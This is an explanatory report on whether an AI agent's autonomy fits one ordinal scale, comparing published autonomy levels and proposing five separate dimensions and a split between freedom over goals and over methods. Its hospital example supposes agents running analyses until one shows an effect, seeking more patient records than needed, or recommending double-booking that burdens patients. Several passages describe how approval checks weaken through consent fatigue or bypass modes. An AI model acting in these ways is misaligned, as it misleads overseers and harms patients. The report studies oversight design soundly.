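# Can the autonomy of an AI agent be captured by a single ordinal scale?

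## What does an ordinal scale of agent autonomy claim?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task through a series of actions, usually with software tools. It may search the web, run code, edit files or send email, while a plain chatbot only returns text. People who build, buy or regulate agents often want to describe how independently an agent acts. Many use an autonomy level, which is a single value, such as 3 out of 5, on a scale from close human control to no human control. Engineers wrote early scales of this kind for undersea vehicles and later for cars, and AI researchers have since written their own. Critics reply that autonomy has several dimensions, such as what an agent can access and how long it runs unattended, and that a single number doesn't show the ones that matter for safety.

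Even the word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which centres on language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Both definitions require some independence, and a scale of autonomy then sorts agents by how much of it they have.

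### Four kinds of scale

How much information a number carries depends on the rule used to assign it. The usual classification of scales comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Stevens counted any assignment of numerals by a rule as measurement, and classified scales by how the numerals can be changed and still serve their purpose.

On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, and a team could renumber all its players without losing information. An ordinal scale adds order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), and any relabelling that keeps the order keeps all the information. An interval scale adds equal steps. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the thermometer, but the zero is a convention, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30,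 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out. Only a ratio scale, such as length or a count of eggs, has a true zero, which makes "twice as much" meaningful.

Autonomy levels are ordinal, like rankings of mineral hardness. Level 4 means more autonomy than level 3, but the scales described below don't specify how much more. Comparisons of average levels can therefore depend on how the levels are numbered. If one office runs three agents at levels 1, 1 and 5, and another runs three at level 2, the first office has the higher mean, 2.3 against 2. Now suppose the five levels are renumbered 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which keeps their order. The first office's agents become 1, 1 and 6, and the second's become 3, 3 and 3. The second office now has the higher mean, 3 against 2.7, though no agent has changed. The second office has the higher median under both numberings.

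Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, which often give useful results. He warned only that they go wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Others object to his whole typology of scales. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that its users ignore both the early criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval* argues that the line between ordinal and interval is too coarse. Neither objection establishes how far apart the levels of autonomy are.

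### From undersea vehicles to cars

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which dealt with the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms. Most later readers know the list from a summary by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers all the options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first and tells the person less at each level. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only if asked at level 8, reports only if it decides to at level 9, and ignores the person altogether at level 10. The lower levels therefore describe which options the computer offers,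 the middle levels whether the person can approve or veto an action, and the upper levels whether the person is told about it.

In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman calls the list one-dimensional because more automation on it always means less human control, and he finds the same trade-off in the levels for self-driving cars. Sheridan was uneasy too, and remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

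The car levels come from SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) defines six. Level 0 is no automation. At level 1 the system supports the driver with steering or speed, and at level 2 with both, while the driver supervises continually. At level 3 the system drives under defined conditions, but a human has to take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At level 4 the conditions are still limited, but nobody has to step in to keep the risk down. At level 5 the system can drive in all conditions in which humans can. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation...*, gives Waymo's robotaxis as the everyday example of level 4.

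Each SAE level combines the answers to several questions. An early one-page chart, SAE's *Automated Driving*, has separate columns for who steers and controls speed, who monitors the road, who takes over when something fails, and in which driving situations the system works. In SAE's *Taxonomy* of 2021, the short labels for levels 1 to 3 were "driver assistance", "partial" and "conditional" automation, but the 2026 labels describe what the human still has to do. SAE warns that these labels are not the definitions.

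Two of SAE's rules also matter for AI agents. First, a level applies to the feature in use at the time, so one car can run at different levels on the same trip. Second, a level describes the role each party is meant to play, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver on the scale.

### One agent at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without its user. It distinguishes five levels by the role that remains for the user, who is whoever issues the first request, whether a person or another AI agent. Its running example keeps everything but the user's role fixed. The agent has a model that can operate a computer's graphical interface, has tools for browsing, running code and writing documents, and shares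 an ordinary desktop computer with its user. At every level, the user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

At level 1 the user is an operator, who breaks the question into parts and does the planning. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a browser, summarises reports on request, and offers code completions when the user starts to chart a dataset. It carries out only what the user has invoked or approved.

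At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they split the work. The agent reads and summarises reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts looping on a search or inventing references, the user can take over its work immediately.

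At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent now plans and does most of the work, asking the user for expertise and preferences as it works. The user can pause the agent, comment on its findings and request changes, but the agent makes the changes itself. For example, the user might ask it to delay the quantitative analysis until they have seen the research questions. The user may have no way to take control.

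At level 4 the user is an approver, who specifies beforehand which actions need approval, such as anything behind a login screen. The agent shows its plan but doesn't invite comment. It chooses the datasets and asks for help only when it needs a password or an access key for an analysis tool. If the user has no key, it changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual one in bullet points and waits for confirmation. A level 3 agent might instead have asked what the user wanted from the report.

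At level 5 the user can only observe, by reading the activity log, or press an emergency off-switch. The agent revises its plan as it reads, downloads government data, writes the analysis code, draws the figures and polishes the report.

Feng and colleagues also list the controls that developers must build at each level, with example systems as they stood in June 2025.

| Level and user's role | Controls the developer must provide | Example systems |
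|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Planning by the user; invocation or approval before actions | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot |
| 2, collaborator | Handover of control in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa |
| 3, consultant | Ways to collect detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4, approver | Approval requests for consequential actions; conditions the user can set | SWE-agent, Manus, Devin |
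| 5, observer | Emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

### Autonomy as a design decision

The model, tools and computer stay the same throughout the example, so only the developer's choices about planning, asking and stopping move the agent from level 1 to level 5. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, which is what an agent is able to do. A very capable agent is low on the scale if it has to consult its user before each action, and a weak one can be high if its tasks are simple and well defined. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on an intention, which grows or shrinks with the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator and does sums all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

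The argument is easier to accept for lowering an agent's autonomy than for raising it. A developer can always make a strong agent consult its user more often. A weak agent that never consults its user is also level 5 by design, but it may fail at the job. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning levels also depends on capability. In an "assisted evaluation", a tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user. If it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, the tester adds the help that a level 4 user would give, then level 3 help, and so on until the agent passes. The help it needed sets its level. An agent could therefore land at level 3 because its developer made it consult the user or because its model was too weak to finish alone. In the second case, a better model would raise the level with no change to how the agent interacts with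 its user.

Other scales start from the tasks a system can do. Lassiter and Bent include one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), who adapted the SAE levels to AI agents: the system can carry out a single automated task at level 1, a range of tasks at level 2, the majority at level 3, all tasks in certain circumstances at level 4, and all tasks without oversight at level 5. If a company requires its research agent to get approval for every action, the agent drops to level 1 when measured by the user's role but stays at the same level when measured by tasks, because it can still do the same ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mix the two measures, since they also define each level by how much oversight remains. An agent that does one narrow job with no oversight therefore matches their level 1 in its range of tasks and their level 5 in its lack of oversight.

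Among the other scales that Lassiter and Bent collect, the OECD's has four grades: the human decides, approves, can step in to stop the system, or is out of the loop. Morris and colleagues (2023) define levels by the AI's role, which rises from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to agent. Feng and colleagues use some of the same names for different levels. "Consultant" is the AI at level 2 on the Morris scale but the user at level 3 on the Feng scale, and collaboration is level 3 on the Morris scale but level 2 on the Feng scale. A buyer therefore learns very little from the label "level 3 agent" without knowing which scale it refers to.

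### Three claims behind one number

A person who rates agents on such a scale may be making up to three claims, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

The first claim is that all agents fall into a single order, so for any two, either one is more autonomous or they are equally autonomous. Numbers can always be ordered this way, but agents may not be. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a relation among numbers is informative only where it matches a relation among the things measured. For mineral hardness, that relation is that harder minerals scratch softer ones. For agents, compare the unsupervised calculator with an agent that has many tools and often stops to ask for feedback. Feng and colleagues can rank the calculator higher because they treat tools as part of agency, not autonomy. Anyone who thinks reach is part of autonomy will find each agent more autonomous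 in one respect, and will need a further argument to say which is more autonomous overall.

A stronger claim is that the same order holds for every purpose. A level 4 agent may store its user's passwords, which Feng and colleagues list as a security concern. A level 5 agent may run in a sealed environment where its actions cannot affect the outside world, one of the few settings in which they think level 5 may be justified. People who agree on these levels may still need to rank the agents differently. A manager working out how many people must be on hand to answer an agent's requests would rank the level 5 agent as more independent, but a security team would worry about the level 4 agent first.

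The remaining claim is that the level predicts something useful, most often risk. This is an empirical question that the other two claims don't settle. A sound order might predict nothing, and a rough grouping might predict accidents well enough to be useful even if some pairs of agents can't be compared. Morris and colleagues attach example risks to their levels, from over-reliance at level 1 to mass displacement of workers at level 4. Feng and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which agents at different levels pose similar risks. A level 5 agent can earn money on its own, while a level 4 agent fails at the same task unless its user clicks to approve a step. A safety framework that tests only for unaided success would rate the level 4 agent as safer, despite the small difference between them. SAE, whose levels are the most familiar, states that its taxonomy is not a safety standard.

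## In what respects can an agent be more or less autonomous?

One agent can be more autonomous than another in some respects and less in others. For example, one may have access to all of a company's systems but need approval for every step, while the other works unattended for days inside a single folder. This section uses five such respects, called dimensions, each rated separately: action scope, permissions, duration without check-in, goal latitude and fallback responsibility.

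### How to rate each dimension

Action scope is the set of systems and kinds of action that an agent can technically reach through its tools. To rate it, a tester lists those systems and notes whether the agent can read, change or delete things in each. Counting tools is less useful. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a tool adds nothing if the agent could already bring about the same outcomes, and a single command line can replace hundreds of narrow tools. Scope can also grow during a run. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes agents that follow a web address from another organisation's agent and end up outside the environment their operator governs. The tester should therefore check whether the agent can leave that environment, as well as read the configuration.

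OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a low action scope by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts with no network access, and on a user's own computer it can typically touch only the current project folder. Microsoft's Scout, an example from Reid and colleagues, has a much higher action scope because it connects to a range of Microsoft apps and draws on the user's chat, email, calendar and contacts.

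Permissions are the actions within that scope that an agent may take without asking for approval. A tester can write a fixed list of actions, such as editing a file, installing a package and publishing code, and mark which ones the agent may take without asking. Counting approval requests instead can mislead. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode for its coding agent, Claude Code, that stops before most file edits, commands and network use, which would rate low on permissions. The "bypassPermissions" mode lets nearly every action through. In "dontAsk" mode, the agent never asks, but the software denies any action that would need approval. Logs from these last two modes would both contain few or no requests, though the agent has far more freedom in "bypassPermissions".

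Some approvals no longer come from people. Claude Code has an auto mode in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and OpenAI lets Codex users send eligible approval requests to a reviewer agent. A permissions rating should therefore record whether a person or a model approves the agent's actions.

Duration without check-in is how long, or for how many actions, an agent works before a person reviews or directs it. The agent's settings determine the longest possible gap, and its logs show the typical one. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the gap may be a single command. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer gap, in an agent that spent ten days reproducing a published result in reinforcement learning. A clock woke the agent at intervals to read its saved state, decide, act and save again. It woke 211 times and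 referred 25 matters to a person, who attended once a day. Its duration without check-in was therefore roughly a day, even though the task took ten.

Goal latitude is how far an agent may interpret, change or set its goals, as distinct from how freely it may choose the means. A rater can list the details needed to judge whether the job is done, then count how many the instruction leaves to the agent. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the example "modernize this service". This instruction remains open until someone specifies the service's boundaries, the behaviour to preserve, the scope of the release, the regression tests and the acceptance criteria. An instruction that specifies all five leaves the agent little latitude. Counting the agent's clarifying questions is a poor substitute, because an agent may guess instead of asking.

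Reid and colleagues describe customer-service agents at the low end, which follow a handbook of standard procedures and refuse to answer when they find no relevant source. Consumer agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes are at the high end and take open-ended requests.

Fallback responsibility is the job of noticing a failure and taking over when the agent cannot continue safely. The rating is low if a person has this job and high if the system does, which is also the difference between SAE's levels 3 and 4 for cars. A tester can interrupt the agent halfway through a task and record who or what notices, and how long recovery takes. Many coding assistants rate low because companies use them where a person can review the output. The ten-day agent rated high for technical failures. Its software gave stalled workers new instructions and restarted dead sessions from a saved file, and a watchdog program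 would halt the agent after repeated restarts. The person still had to make certain listed kinds of decisions, so a rater should say which failures the rating covers.

### One coding agent, one setting at a time

Suppose a team runs a coding agent on a copy of one project, behind a firewall that blocks network access. The agent may edit files and run tests without asking, but it needs approval for anything else. It stops for review after an hour. A developer instructs it to make one failing test pass without changing the other tests, and watches for failures. The team then changes one setting at a time, restoring each before changing the next.

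| Setting | At the start | After the change | Rating that rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Blocked | Open | Action scope |
| Approval rule | Approval for all but edits and tests | No approval | Permissions |
| Run limit | One hour | Eight hours | Duration without check-in |
| Instruction | Make one failing test pass | Modernise the service | Goal latitude |
| Who is on call | The developer | Automatic recovery from a saved state | Fallback responsibility |

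The other four ratings do not change in any of these cases. With the network open, the agent can download a package but still has to ask first. Without the approval rule, it can delete the project's files without asking, but the firewall still keeps it offline. A longer run limit gives it more time but no new actions. Under the broad instruction, the agent may conclude that the service needs a different database, but it can't contact one. If a colleague replaces the developer on call, the agent's fallback responsibility stays low because a person still has that role.

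OpenAI's Codex has separate controls for the first two settings. The sandbox limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask first. Full access requires changing both. If the user turns off approval requests but leaves the sandbox in place, the agent works without interruption inside it.

### Where one setting limits another

Some combinations are impossible by definition. Permissions cover only actions within the agent's scope, so an agent with no network connection cannot meaningfully have permission to post online.

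Approval rules also limit duration. Suppose the coding agent takes an action every 30 seconds. If one action in ten needs a person's approval, the agent works for about five minutes between stops, and raising the run limit from one hour to eight doesn't lengthen that interval. If every action needs approval, the agent has to stop before each one. Removing the approval rules doesn't guarantee long runs, since an agent that needs no approvals can still be made to stop every ten minutes for a review.

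Designers have two ways around this. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode denies the action and lets the agent continue with what it is already allowed to do, which helps only if that is enough for the task. Nijkamp and colleagues instead saved the person's answers as standing decisions that the agent read at every wake-up, so past approvals covered later actions and the agent could continue while the person was away. Frequent requests also lead to what Reid and colleagues call consent fatigue, in which people start to approve repeated requests without reading them. The agent then formally has few permissions, but nobody is really checking its actions.

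Long runs also make fallback responsibility harder to carry out. Nijkamp and colleagues argue that over several days every component fails at least once, so recovery can't depend on a person's attention. If someone checks once a day, a failure at a random time goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average. The developer may still be responsible for an overnight run, but can't respond to failures while asleep. A team that lengthens its runs has to automate more of the recovery, put someone on night duty, or accept the delay.

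Products can also tie settings together. Under Codex's "on-request" policy, the agent works freely inside the sandbox and asks for approval only when it needs to go outside it. If a user extends the sandbox to include the network, the agent gains network access and can use it without asking, so one change raises two ratings. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a finer rule for the company's own staff, which allows expected network destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

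The five dimensions are therefore separate but not fully independent. Within the limits above, an operator can usually change one without changing the others. Only data on agents now in use can show whether their ratings tend to rise together.

### Technical designs that separate the dimensions

Software that controls agents has to store these settings somewhere, and several designs from 2026 store them separately. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a system that adjusts an agent's authority as the evidence for trusting it changes. In its version for trading agents, autonomy has five levels:

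- A0: the agent only observes.
- A1: it analyses and proposes.
- A2: it acts after a person or an equivalent outside check confirms.
- A3: it acts alone within limits.
- A4: it can also delegate to other agents.

A separate list specifies which types of action the agent can take. An agent with "place order" on its list needs confirmation for each order at A2 but not at A3, though the list is the same in both cases. Shajari uses "permission" for any action on the list, including those that need approval. In the terms used in the table above, however, moving from A2 to A3 increases the agent's permissions without changing its action scope.

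Shajari's sample profile shows how much detail a single level leaves out. The agent may trade only Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple shares, at up to level A3, and may not withdraw cash. It can place a $15,000 order alone, needs a person's approval for a $25,000 order, and may not place a $35,000 order. The full record of an agent's authority has eleven components, including spending limits, delegation rights and an expiry time.

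Shajari does not assume that these components are independent. The largest order an agent may place could depend on what it is trading or on its autonomy level. The autonomy levels also overlap with other components, since approval separates A2 from A3 and delegation separates A3 from A4, yet each is also a component of its own. One event can change several components at once. If the evidence for safe trading lapses, the sample policy cuts the agent to A1, lowers the order limit to $1,000 and requires human approval. Shajari's tests show that software can store and enforce the settings separately in one trading prototype with a simulated broker, but they did not cover applications other than trading.

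*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) starts from the authority that a user delegates to an agent. The user can delegate all of their authority or restrict the agent to certain resources and actions. They can also make the delegation depend on a condition, such as the user's region, or have it expire at a set time. A depth limit controls how many times agents may pass the authority on, and a limit of zero forbids it. Another type of delegation requires several people to authorise it.

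In one of their examples, Bob gives an agent authority for an hour. The agent has access to an engineering folder only while Bob himself may view it, the hour has not run out, and the agent has an active session in the engineering area. The hour limits the agent's authority but does not determine its duration without check-in, because Bob might watch the agent throughout or ignore it until the hour ends. Depth is not one of the five dimensions, so a rater would have to record an agent's ability to enlist other agents under action scope, and its freedom to do so without being asked under permissions.

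Nijkamp and colleagues place agents on two axes. Autonomy is the share of decisions an agent takes without a person, and horizon is the length of the work needed to reach the goal, measured in actions, time or tokens (the units of text a model processes). As the horizon grows, the work exceeds four limits in some order: the amount of text the model can consider at once, the time the program keeps running, the time between a person's visits, and the time between failures. The software must handle these limits itself at high autonomy, whereas at low autonomy a person handles them by restarting the program or reminding the agent what it was doing.

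A long horizon therefore doesn't imply high autonomy, since a person could make every decision in a ten-day project. Horizon also differs from duration without check-in, which corresponds to the interval between visits. The ten-day run shows that an agent can be high on both axes, but it was a single project, and Nijkamp and colleagues call it an existence proof.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* also uses two axes with five levels each, giving 25 combinations. One axis is the user's involvement, adapted from the levels of Feng and colleagues, and the other is what the agent can accomplish with its tools and information. Laws and company policies can limit either one. For instance, a privacy rule may bar an agent from certain data, and another rule may reserve a decision for a human.

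### Capability and other ways to divide autonomy

Capability, or what an agent is able to do, is not one of the five dimensions. If the team gives its coding agent a stronger model, the agent may fix more tests, but the firewall, approval rule, run limit, instruction and person on call stay the same, so none of the five ratings has to change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise separates how much autonomy a system is granted from how reliably the system uses it.

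A stronger agent can do more good or harm with the same access, so a risk assessment needs information about both capability and access. But evaluators often combine the two. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Capability can also affect measurements from logs. Under the same run limit, a weak agent that keeps getting stuck will return to its user sooner than a strong one, which is a reason to report the limit alongside the typical time between returns.

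*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, instead separates autonomy, which depends on how someone configures the agent, from action space, which depends on its tools. It adds goal complexity, the ability to break down a high-level objective and adapt plans over long periods. This ability depends on the model and its memory, so much of it is what this report calls capability.

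*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Independent operation means proceeding on reasonable assumptions without constant oversight, which overlaps with several of the five dimensions. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks, and goal persistence is how far it pursues a goal despite obstacles. An evaluator would have to test for these two because they don't appear in the system's settings. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as continuous and dependent on self-directedness, self-sufficiency and the context in which the system operates.

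These differences affect how a rating responds to a change in the agent. If a company gives its agent the password to a database, the agent's action scope increases. Reid and colleagues would record a larger "action space", which for them covers both tools and permissions, and Feng and colleagues would record more agency. But the agent would be no more autonomous under either group's definition.

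## How does freedom over goals differ from freedom over methods?

A company can give an agent a goal and let it choose the method, or it can fix the method and let the agent choose what to use it for. Goal latitude, one of the five dimensions above, covers only the choice of goal. Method latitude is how far an agent may choose the means to a goal that someone else has set. Permissions and action scope limit an agent's methods, but instructions can too. For example, a coding agent may have permission to edit every file but be told to fix a bug without changing the database code.

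### Agents that set their own goals

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, treats autonomy as a relation, so an agent is always autonomous from something, such as its environment or other agents. Autonomy from other agents comes in two forms. Executive autonomy is freedom over means. A delivery drone has it if it plans its own route to an address someone else chose. Motivational autonomy, or goal autonomy, is freedom over ends. An agent with it adopts another agent's goal only when doing so serves a goal of its own.

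Luck and d'Inverno, in *Autonomy*, define autonomy as generating one's own goals. They count anything that serves a goal as an agent, even if it adopted that goal from another agent. If every agent adopted its goals from another, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own, and only those are autonomous. Autonomous agents generate goals from motivations, which are desires or preferences that don't specify any state of affairs to bring about. For example, greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it may produce.

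On what Luck and d'Inverno call the strong view, an agent either generates its own goals or it doesn't, so autonomy has no degrees. Much practical work instead takes a weak view, in which autonomy means independence, which does come in degrees. Luck and d'Inverno accept independence as a useful approximation, but an agent that generates its own goals may still depend on others to achieve one of them. If they are right, a level from 1 to 5 can rank agents by independence but not by autonomy in the strong sense. They also doubt that every application needs autonomy, and warn that the strong kind could be very dangerous in a system that controls tanks or missiles. By definition, nobody can control such an agent from outside, so its designers would have to rely on the motivations they built into it.

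### Strategic and operational autonomy at work

Research on human employees makes a similar distinction. For *Autonomy in the Industrial R&D Lab*, Bailyn (1984) interviewed scientists and engineers in the central research labs of large American and British companies. Bailyn defines strategic autonomy as the freedom to set one's own research agenda. Operational autonomy is the freedom to decide how to attack a problem once someone has set it, within the resources available.

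The labs often gave scientists freedom over goals but not over methods. Managers believed that scientists work best when left alone, so they gave new staff little direction. But the managers still had to produce results that the business could use, so they required sign-offs for the details of the work. Most of the staff wanted the reverse, to be told what the company needed and then choose how to do it. A manager who knew only that staff wanted "more autonomy" might have given them even more freedom to pick problems.

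Bailyn asked 18 professionals in one lab to place themselves on a grid that scored operational and strategic autonomy from 1 to 9. Seven rated their operational autonomy higher, five rated their strategic autonomy higher, and six rated the two equally. People who gave themselves a high score on one tended to score high on the other, with a correlation of 0.48, but the sample was so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.77. The relation also changed with the job and with who was judging it. When Bailyn asked about the ideal manager, the correlation was −0.70 among nine people who leaned towards technical careers and +0.55 among seven who leaned towards management.

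Bailyn also had performance evaluations for ten of the 18. The five top performers recalled starting their careers with an average of 3.1 for strategic autonomy and 5.8 for operational autonomy, while the five average performers recalled starting at 5.6 on both. This fits Bailyn's proposal that a research career should begin with assigned problems and free methods. But the averages rest on ten people's memories, and Bailyn calls the data scanty.

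Later work on research teams also distinguishes the two. In *Autonomous inventions, problem formulation, and inventive outcomes*, Yang, Criscuolo and Sharapov report that earlier studies linked operational autonomy (freedom over methods) to greater creativity, but that the effects of strategic autonomy (freedom over which problems to work on) remain underexplored. Evidence that people do better when they choose their methods therefore does not show that choosing their problems has the same effect.

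Psychologists who study job design divide autonomy differently. Breaugh's 1985 questionnaire has separate scales for method autonomy (how to do the work), scheduling autonomy (when to do it) and criteria autonomy (which standards others will judge it by). Breaugh complained that the usual measures mixed up autonomy with how far one person's work depends on other people's. Data from two organisations suggested that all three scales were reliable and valid, and *Further investigation of the work autonomy scales* (Breaugh, 1999) reports two more studies of them.

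Criteria autonomy falls between freedom over goals and freedom over methods. Suppose a manager tells an agent to make a website "fast enough" and lets it decide how fast that is. The agent then sets the standard for success on a project it didn't choose. Under the rating method described earlier, this counts as goal latitude because the instruction omits a detail needed to judge whether the job is done.

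### One research task, four instructions

Suppose a hospital has an agent study missed appointments in several runs, with the same model, data and tools but different instructions.

| Goal latitude | Method latitude | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Estimate how much text reminders reduce missed appointments, by comparing last year's rates for patients who got reminders and patients who didn't |
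| Low | High | Estimate how much text reminders reduce missed appointments, by whatever analysis you think best |
| High | Low | Find something worth knowing about missed appointments, using only last year's bookings and a comparison of rates |
| High | High | Look into missed appointments and do whatever seems useful |

An agent with little freedom over either goals or methods must follow its assigned procedure even if the procedure is flawed. Suppose it is told to test whether clinic reminders reduce missed appointments by comparing patients who got reminders with patients who didn't. Perhaps the clinics sent reminders only to patients who often miss appointments, and the reminders cut those patients' missed-appointment rate from 40% to 30%. The other patients miss 10%, so the comparison makes reminders appear to triple the rate when they actually reduced it. The agent may be able to see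 why, but it isn't allowed to use a better method.

With a fixed goal and free methods, the agent can correct for this. It can also try one analysis after another until one shows an effect. If reminders had no effect, and each of 20 independent analyses had a 5% chance of showing one anyway, the chance of at least one false finding would be 64%. A hospital that grants this freedom has to ask for a record of every analysis the agent ran, including the ones it dropped.

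An agent that can choose its goal but not its method will tend to choose questions that the method can answer. It might correctly report that patients miss more appointments on Mondays, although the hospital needed to know whether they could get there by bus. Bailyn's interviewees knew this failure well, and one had found that one could do "a perfect job and still be a flop" by doing the wrong job.

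An agent with freedom over both goals and methods may decide to predict which patients will miss appointments, then recommend that the hospital double-book their slots. Patients with unreliable transport would wait longest, though nobody at the hospital had decided that fuller clinics justified this. The work is also hard to review because there is no agreed question or procedure to check it against. Bailyn thought that in the labs this position suited only a few people with many years of experience, preferably for a limited term.

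An agent that chooses both its goals and its methods is more autonomous than one that chooses neither. There is no obvious order between an agent that chooses only the question and one that chooses only the analysis, just as there is none between an unsupervised calculator and an agent with many tools.

### When a method is also a goal

The same choice can be a goal or a method, depending on where one starts. If the hospital's agent decides to model which patients the clinics sent reminders to, the model is a method for estimating the effect of reminders, but it is also the goal of every step in building it. Similarly, the bank robbery in Luck and d'Inverno's example would be a method for someone whose goal is to own a million dollars. They call it a goal only because the motive they give for it is greed, which, unlike owning a million dollars, doesn't describe a state to be achieved.

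A rater can deal with this by defining the goal as the result that whoever assigned the task asked for and will judge the work by. Anything the agent chooses in order to get there is a method. If the hospital's agent passes the modelling to a second agent, the model is the second agent's goal, because that is what it was told to produce. Freedom over methods can still be risky. An agent with a fixed goal and free methods may decide that it needs access to more patient records, and that decision could do more harm than a badly chosen research question.

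Vague instructions also blur the line between goals and methods. "Modernize this service", an example from Armesto and Kolb, leaves the agent to decide what a modernised service would be. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that an explicit theory of delegation could specify an agent's level of autonomy, with that level determined by how much a person delegates. Freedom over goals then comes in degrees, contrary to the strong view. An agent that fills in missing acceptance criteria has set part of its goal, while someone else has set the rest. Bailyn's managers likewise handed over goals by not giving clear assignments.

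### Who can revoke the goal

How much freedom an agent has also doesn't determine who can withdraw its authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) is mainly about how an agent should decide whether and when to act, but it also distinguishes delegated agents from autonomous ones by whether anyone holds a mandate over them. A mandate is an authorisation that specifies what an agent may do on behalf of a person or organisation, who can revoke it. An agent without a mandate holder is autonomous, even if its goals originally came from outside.

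Ferreira's account can reverse Luck and d'Inverno's classification of an agent. Suppose an assistant watches its user's messages all day and forms its own goals from built-in preferences, under a standing mandate that the user can revoke. Luck and d'Inverno would call it autonomous because it generates its goals, while Ferreira would call it delegated. Suppose instead that someone gives an agent a fixed goal and then gives up all authority over it. Ferreira would call that agent autonomous, but Luck and d'Inverno would not, because it never generated a goal.

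Ferreira also separates the mandate from the off-switch. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, while the holder of the mandate can end the agent's authority to act for them. These may be different parties, as when a vendor runs an agent on a customer's behalf. The theory has no empirical results yet. A mandate determines only what an agent is entitled to do, so a tester would still have to revoke one to see whether the agent stops.

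The distinction between goals and methods holds despite these objections, but only relative to a particular assignment. A rater has to name the assignment, then record which details of the result and which steps the assignment leaves open. The rater records separately who can revoke the assignment.

### Who makes the decisions in coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures a similar division in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, by about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning decisions (the aim, the approach and the standard for finishing) and execution decisions (such as which files to edit or commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions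 and 20% of the execution decisions.

A single figure for Claude's share of all decisions, which is how Nijkamp and colleagues define autonomy, would hide this pattern. In a session with 10 planning decisions and 30 execution decisions, divided in the average proportions, Claude makes 3 of the planning decisions and 24 of the execution decisions, or 68% of the total. In a session with 30 planning decisions and 10 execution decisions, it makes 9 and 8, or 43%. Claude looks much less autonomous in the second session, though its share of each kind of decision is the same.

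Claude took about 10 actions on average after each instruction. It took about 16 where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about 8 where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. But a long run can follow a precise instruction as well as a vague one. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for users whom the model rated as experts at the task, against about 5 for novices, and one sign of expertise was how precisely the user framed directions.

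The study measures who made each decision, which is not quite the same as latitude, because a user may be happy to let Claude plan but do the planning anyway. What the study counts as planning also differs from goal latitude as defined here, because it includes the choice of approach, which is partly a matter of method. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, a substantial share of activity in which nobody is there to steer, and relied on a model to classify the transcripts.

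### Agents that departed from their assignment

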